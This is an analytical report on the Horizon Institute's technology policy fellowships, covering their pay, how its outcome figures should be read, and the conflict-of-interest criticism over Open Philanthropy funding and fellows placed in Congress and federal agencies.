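Higher pay should help Horizon recruit people from technology companies, but it makes large cohorts expensive. Thirty-five mid-level fellows on the 2027 terms would cost up to $5.4 million a year, slightly more than Horizon's total spending in 2024. Junior fellows would lower the cost, while senior fellows and second terms would raise it.

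### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In July 2026, Horizon took applications for a faster program for people with relevant experience. The program's fellows work full-time on AI security in executive branch offices. Ogar (2026) explains in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* that the latest AI models had drawn attention to security risks, and that the government lacked staff who understood them.

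Applications closed on July 22, and interviews, a short work test and reference checks were to follow within weeks. Horizon wanted placements to begin as soon as possible. Its call for applicants describes no training phase. Horizon was looking for people who could contribute "from day one", including some who had worked in government before.

The eligibility rules are stricter in some ways. Applicants must be US citizens, which would exclude Katrin, and Horizon prefers people who have or have had a security clearance. Nearly all the jobs are in Washington, but a few fellows may work remotely or from another city where the agency has an office, such as San Francisco.

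| | Typical experience | Salary, before a stipend for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow | 2 to 6 or more years | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
| Senior fellow | 10 to 15 or more years | From $250,000 |

At both levels, the starting salary is at least 30 percent higher than in the 2027 Horizon Fellowship. The gap is largest for people early in their careers. A security engineer with two years of experience would normally enter the Horizon Fellowship as a junior fellow, who can work only at a think tank and is paid at an annual rate of $78,000. In the rapid program, the same engineer could earn $170,000 at a federal agency. Horizon is probably paying for skills that companies also want, and for people who can leave their jobs at short notice.

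The IPA's 90-day rule could be a bigger obstacle here. If Horizon hired someone on August 1 and placed them through the IPA, they could not start at an agency until the end of October. Horizon could avoid the delay by using another legal route, but the call for applicants doesn't name one. It is also unclear how many people the program has placed so far.

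## What the results show, and the dispute over privately paid staff

Horizon publishes several figures on how its fellows and other participants fare, and all of them look good. It doesn't appear to have published any comparison with similar people who never took part.

### Results

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | Fellows who found a host after training |
| Over 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government jobs |
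| 100% (given in 2025) | Alumni who moved into such jobs or went to graduate school |
| More than 150 | Career transitions across all of Horizon's programs |

The matching rate depends on whom Horizon includes. The early program only called people "fellows" if they had a host, so a matching rate for fellows would have been 100 percent by definition. Open Philanthropy's count for the first cycle was fairer because it started from the finalists, all 15 of whom found a host. Horizon doesn't say whether its current rate covers people who drop out during training.

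Even a perfect rate would be weak evidence that fellows are useful, because hosts get them for free. A host gives stronger evidence when it later hires a fellow with its own money, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

The two alumni figures differ because only one counts graduate school. In its 2025 call for applicants, reposted by PCDN, Horizon wrote that more than 90 percent of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government roles. It also wrote that 100 percent had gone on to policy and public service positions "or to graduate programs". Horizon had only dozens of alumni then, so the gap was probably a handful of people. The 2027 announcement, reposted by Binghamton University, includes only the 90 percent figure.

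Neither figure shows how long alumni stay. Horizon also doesn't define "policy role", so the term might include a job on an AI company's policy team. In its call for the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) expected that some fellows might go on to AI governance work at technology firms or effective altruism organizations, and considered the fellowship useful for them too.

Higher pay could also change the alumni figure. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't work for a government salary afterwards. At the time, most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. The 2027 cohort will get $130,000, so its members may find it harder to stay on at a government salary.

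The 150 career transitions are the hardest to interpret because they include people who never held a fellowship. In a January 2026 job advert, *Program Director Talent*, Horizon wrote that it had supported over 1,000 people through events, advising and headhunting, leading to "many dozens" of job transitions. Headhunting may well explain a person's new job, but someone who attended one event might have changed jobs anyway.

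None of these figures show how many fellows would have gone into public service without the fellowship. Suppose Katrin finishes her year at the Senate committee and takes a job at the agency that approves diagnostic software. She would count as a success for Horizon, but she had already written articles about hospital software and was willing to move to Washington for a policy job, so she might have got there without the fellowship a year or two later. Horizon selects people who want to work in public service, so a high share of them would probably end up there even if the fellowship made little difference.

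Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, along with other people in Washington policy. All the fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. It did not say how it chose the interviewees, and people whose salaries Horizon had paid are likely to speak well of the program. Founders Pledge was also writing to recommend Horizon to donors.

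The feedback on Horizon's AI policy workshop is even weaker evidence, because people who travel to Washington for three days of career advice are already interested in policy careers. According to Harvard, last year's workshop had 42 participants, and nearly 90 percent said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards.

The fellowship probably brings some people into government who would not otherwise have joined, since Zwetsloot saw at CSET how reluctant employers were to hire technical people with no policy background. The number is unknown. Horizon could estimate it roughly by checking where applicants who reached the final round and just missed a place were working three years later.

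It is harder to tell whether the fellowship improves policy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he expected many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people around who can answer policymakers' questions. Such benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

### Conflicts of interest

The fellowship became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

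Politico wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". It based this on Open Philanthropy's general job description and the photographs from the closed Senate forum, and did not identify any bill that a fellow had drafted. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Some fellows very likely helped write AI bills, since that was part of the job, but their influence on the text is unknown.

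Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He saw "a conflict of interest" at Horizon because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

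Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that it was "misguided" to think the funders or grantees wanted to make money. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

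This mostly answers the suspicion of personal profit, although a charity that owns Anthropic shares still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. It doesn't answer the rest of Stretton's objection, because a funder can have a policy interest without profiting from it. Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to act on catastrophic risks from AI.

Stretton's rule would bar most fellows from working on the subjects they know. If one of Horizon's donors had an interest in how the government regulates AI, Katrin could not work on a bill about diagnostic software, even though her committee wanted her for that work. To avoid this, Horizon would have to find donors with no interest in AI policy, who have little reason to pay for AI fellows.

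Horizon's main defense is that host offices direct the fellows' work and that Horizon takes no policy positions. The host offices that answered Politico's questions said that their own staff or the senator made the decisions. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want "specific policy outcomes" from the fellowship.

Supervision is a good answer to the charge that Horizon gives fellows instructions, and no published evidence shows that it does. Supervision is a weaker check on a fellow's own views, since an office that takes a fellow because nobody there understands AI may not notice when the fellow's technical advice leans one way. The office may also miss a slant in advice from a company's lobbyist, who, unlike the fellow, doesn't report to its chief of staff.

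### Present harms and disclosure

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on human extinction would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought that licensing would entrench the biggest companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller firms.

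Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has little attention to spare for technology and that people in Washington feel they "get one shot". If he is right, time spent on one kind of risk leaves less for another, which is a reason to take Raji's worry seriously.

The fellows' work doesn't match Raji's account very well. Early fellows studied how to audit AI tools for equity and worked on fairness in government technology, which address the kinds of harm she had in mind. But she objected to Open Philanthropy's whole network, including its much larger grants to think tanks, and a few fellows' work on fairness isn't enough to show whether that network changed what Congress paid attention to.

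David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He suspected that paying fellows through Horizon was a way to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only looked independent.

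The fellows' identities were public. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists members of the first cohort by name with their hosts, including Heinrich's office and a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and Horizon has published fellows' biographies on its website. Skaggs has a stronger case about Horizon's funding. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy, and much of the later money came through donor-advised funds, which conceal the original donor.

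### Whether Horizon screens for beliefs

Hosts choose from a pool that someone else has already selected, so a funder could influence policy through that selection without telling a fellow what to do. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagree about those risks.

The early program did consider something close to this. Open Philanthropy's first call for applicants, in 2021, listed three main criteria, the first of which was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Open Philanthropy told applicants that the application form asked how their "interests and plans align with Open Philanthropy's goals" on the effects of technology.

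By the second call, in 2022, the wording was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the organizers would look at applicants who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The document also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

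The two halves are compatible, because someone can think that catastrophic risks deserve study and still believe that AI is unlikely to cause one, or that most proposed regulation would make things worse. But an applicant who thought the subject was a distraction, as Raji and Venkatasubramanian largely did, would have had trouble showing "alignment" with those priorities. The criterion therefore favored people who thought the subject was important, though it didn't require them to hold a particular view on it.

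This matters for Politico's story because every fellow in Congress in October 2023 came from the first two cohorts, which Open Philanthropy recruited with those calls. Zwetsloot's denial may well be accurate for Horizon's later selections. By the time Politico wrote its story, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the language from the 2022 document, and the 2027 announcement has no such criterion.

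Some evidence suggests that fellows vary in their views. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner in November 2025 that some are skeptical of effective altruism or export controls. The source was anonymous and presumably friendly to Horizon, but the newspaper also reported that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

### Republican scrutiny

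Senator Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue of outside pay in July 2024, when he wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about staff on loan under the IPA. The White House had announced that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days under President Biden's executive order on AI, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that outside organizations had supplied the rest of the staff needed for the work.

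Cruz didn't mention Horizon in his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) or in the committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He did name Moskovitz, who he said was "paying the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He cited a New York Post article for this and Politico's 2023 report elsewhere in the letter, so he probably meant Horizon fellows. His own committee had hosted a Horizon fellow when Democrats controlled it.

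Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. That is a stretch in Moskovitz's case, since the money came from a philanthropy. Cruz's complaint about transparency is much stronger. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the government's personnel office lacked complete data on these assignments and did not know how often agencies used them, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*. Cruz asked the Commerce Department to provide, by July 15, each person's title, office and duties and a copy of the written agreement. It is unclear what the department sent him.

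The Washington Examiner's 2026 report on the Biden White House concerns the same law and funder but a different organization. Ben Buchanan, who helped design limits on chip exports to China, came to the White House on loan from CSET. Georgetown University kept paying him, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid his salary. Buchanan said he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and pointed out that President Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

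In November 2025 the Washington Examiner reported on Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August, Banks had introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defense bill. While hosting the fellow, Banks's office also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

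Many effective altruists favor export controls, so the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks's office did not respond, and the article gives no evidence that the fellow played a role. The bill could have come about without the fellow, because national security hawks support export controls for their own reasons. Horizon replied that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organizations entirely direct fellows' work.

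The newspaper also objected that many fellows get permanent government jobs, which prolongs Horizon's influence. Horizon counts those jobs as successes. Readers' views of the 90 percent figure will depend partly on whether they think the selection was fair.

**The campaign against effective altruism.** In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) and *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) both reported that officials were treating effective altruists as an enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini,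 2026).

There is no public evidence so far that Horizon has lost a placement over this. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed two weeks before the first of these reports, and that cohort's fellows won't approach agencies until April. Horizon says some of its alumni now work at the Department of War, so a change of attitude there would matter.

### Other fellowships and staff on the public payroll

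When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups also pay for technology fellows in Congress. The closest parallel is TechCongress, which has 15 fellows in its 2026 class, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Eight work for Democratic members or committee staff, six for Republicans, and one for the House Appropriations Committee.

Several TechCongress fellows work on the same subjects as Horizon's fellows. One handles export controls and semiconductor policy for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another covers AI in Senator Mike Rounds's office. If the objection is that privately funded fellows work on laws their donors care about, it may also apply to TechCongress, depending on who its donors are.

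The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has had a more direct link to industry. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies helped pay for a group of AI fellows it placed in the Senate in 2023. Those companies had a commercial interest in the bills under discussion, while Open Philanthropy's interest was mainly ideological. Stretton's rule would apply at least as strongly to the AAAS fellows, so the comparison makes Horizon look less unusual but does not rebut his objection.

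Nor are these programs wholly separate from Horizon. It has given TechCongress $240,000 and AAAS $150,000, according to Impala, a database of grants.

Congress could avoid the conflict by hiring its own experts, as Representative Nathaniel Moran plans to do. Moran told Irwin that he will have an AI fellow on his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, working alongside the aide who already covers AI and other topics. He is looking for someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, much like the people Horizon wants. He would choose the fellow himself, without an outside organization selecting candidates first.

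One office can't replace a program of 35 fellows, though Irwin reports that others may follow. Moran also doesn't sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, where an expert might have more effect on the final text. Zwetsloot told Politico that ideally government offices would have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped programs like Horizon's would one day be "no longer necessary".
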